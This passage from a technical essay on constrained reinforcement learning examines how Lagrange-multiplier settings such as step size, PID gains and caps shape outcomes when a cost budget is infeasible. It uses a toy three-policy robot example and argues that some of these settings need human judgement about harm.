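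The sweep takes little compute here because changing λ requires no retraining. With ordinary constrained training, trying eight multipliers would take eight full runs.

### A step size that sets the penalty

Ramirez and colleagues write that the step size affects how well training solves the problem but doesn't change the problem itself. This is true if the budget is feasible and training lasts long enough. If the budget is infeasible, the final λ depends on the step size and the number of updates.

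The table shows the difference for the three-policy robot, with A (return 10, cost 10), B (return 6, cost 4) and C (return 0, cost 2), assuming it always follows the best policy for the current λ. It compares an attainable budget of 5 with an infeasible budget of 1 over 1,000 updates, starting from λ = 0. The figures for the budget of 5 are averages late in training, while those for the budget of 1 describe the final policy.

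| Step size | Budget of 5: cost, return | Budget of 1: cost, return | Budget of 1: final λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 0.45 |
| 0.0005 | 5, 6.67 | 4, 6 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 5, 6.67 | 2, 0 | 102 |
| 1 | 5, 5.5 | 2, 0 | 1,008 |

With a budget of 5, the smallest step size is too slow for 1,000 updates, but more training would fix that. The other step sizes all bring the average cost to exactly 5, though at a step size of 1 the multiplier is unstable, swinging between 0 and 5, and the robot loses some return.

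With a budget of 1, the step size decides whether the robot ends on A, B or C. The designer never chose between these outcomes, and most people regard the step size as a technical detail. More training would eventually take the robot to C in every case, but a neural network may learn very differently at λ = 1,008 than at λ = 102.

The settings that Spoor and colleagues used would produce a similar difference. If a budget were infeasible and the violation stayed at 10 for all 1,750 batches, the published update rules would raise λ by about 610 under dual ascent and by less than 2 under PID control. Their PID controller also has a cap of 100, which it would never come near.

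Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that never stops growing is a useful diagnostic, because it often means the constraint is unattainable. However, this helps only if someone monitors the multiplier and responds to its growth.

### Settings that more experiments cannot choose

If a budget is feasible with a finite λ*, then η, the PID gains, ρ and the smoothing weights affect only speed and stability, as long as training runs to convergence. Experiments can compare their values on agreed criteria, namely how soon the cost reaches the budget, how much it oscillates and how much return the policy earns. Software can therefore search for good values, adapt them during training or supply defaults that work on many tasks. If it is unclear whether the real budget is attainable, the designer can tune these settings on a looser budget that some known policy meets.

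The cap λmax, the decay coefficient ξ and the penalty h(u) for relaxing the budget are different because they determine how much violation training accepts in exchange for return when the budget is infeasible. With a budget of 1, for example, a cap of 2 left the three-policy robot on B, while a cap of 10 moved it to C. Further runs can measure both outcomes more precisely, but they can't show which is better, because that depends on how much harm two extra units of cost would do.

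A designer can tune the cap like any other hyperparameter when the budget is feasible, because any value above λ* leaves the solution unchanged. A designer who wants the smallest possible violation, whatever the loss of return, can also tune it this way. Experiments can then show how high a cap a neural network tolerates.

In every other case of an infeasible budget, somebody has to decide how much violation to accept. The designer can avoid choosing a penalty weight by setting a second, looser budget as a fallback, or by having training stop and report failure if no policy complies. Both rules are easier for a reviewer to understand than a step size, but they still require a judgement about the harm that the cost represents.
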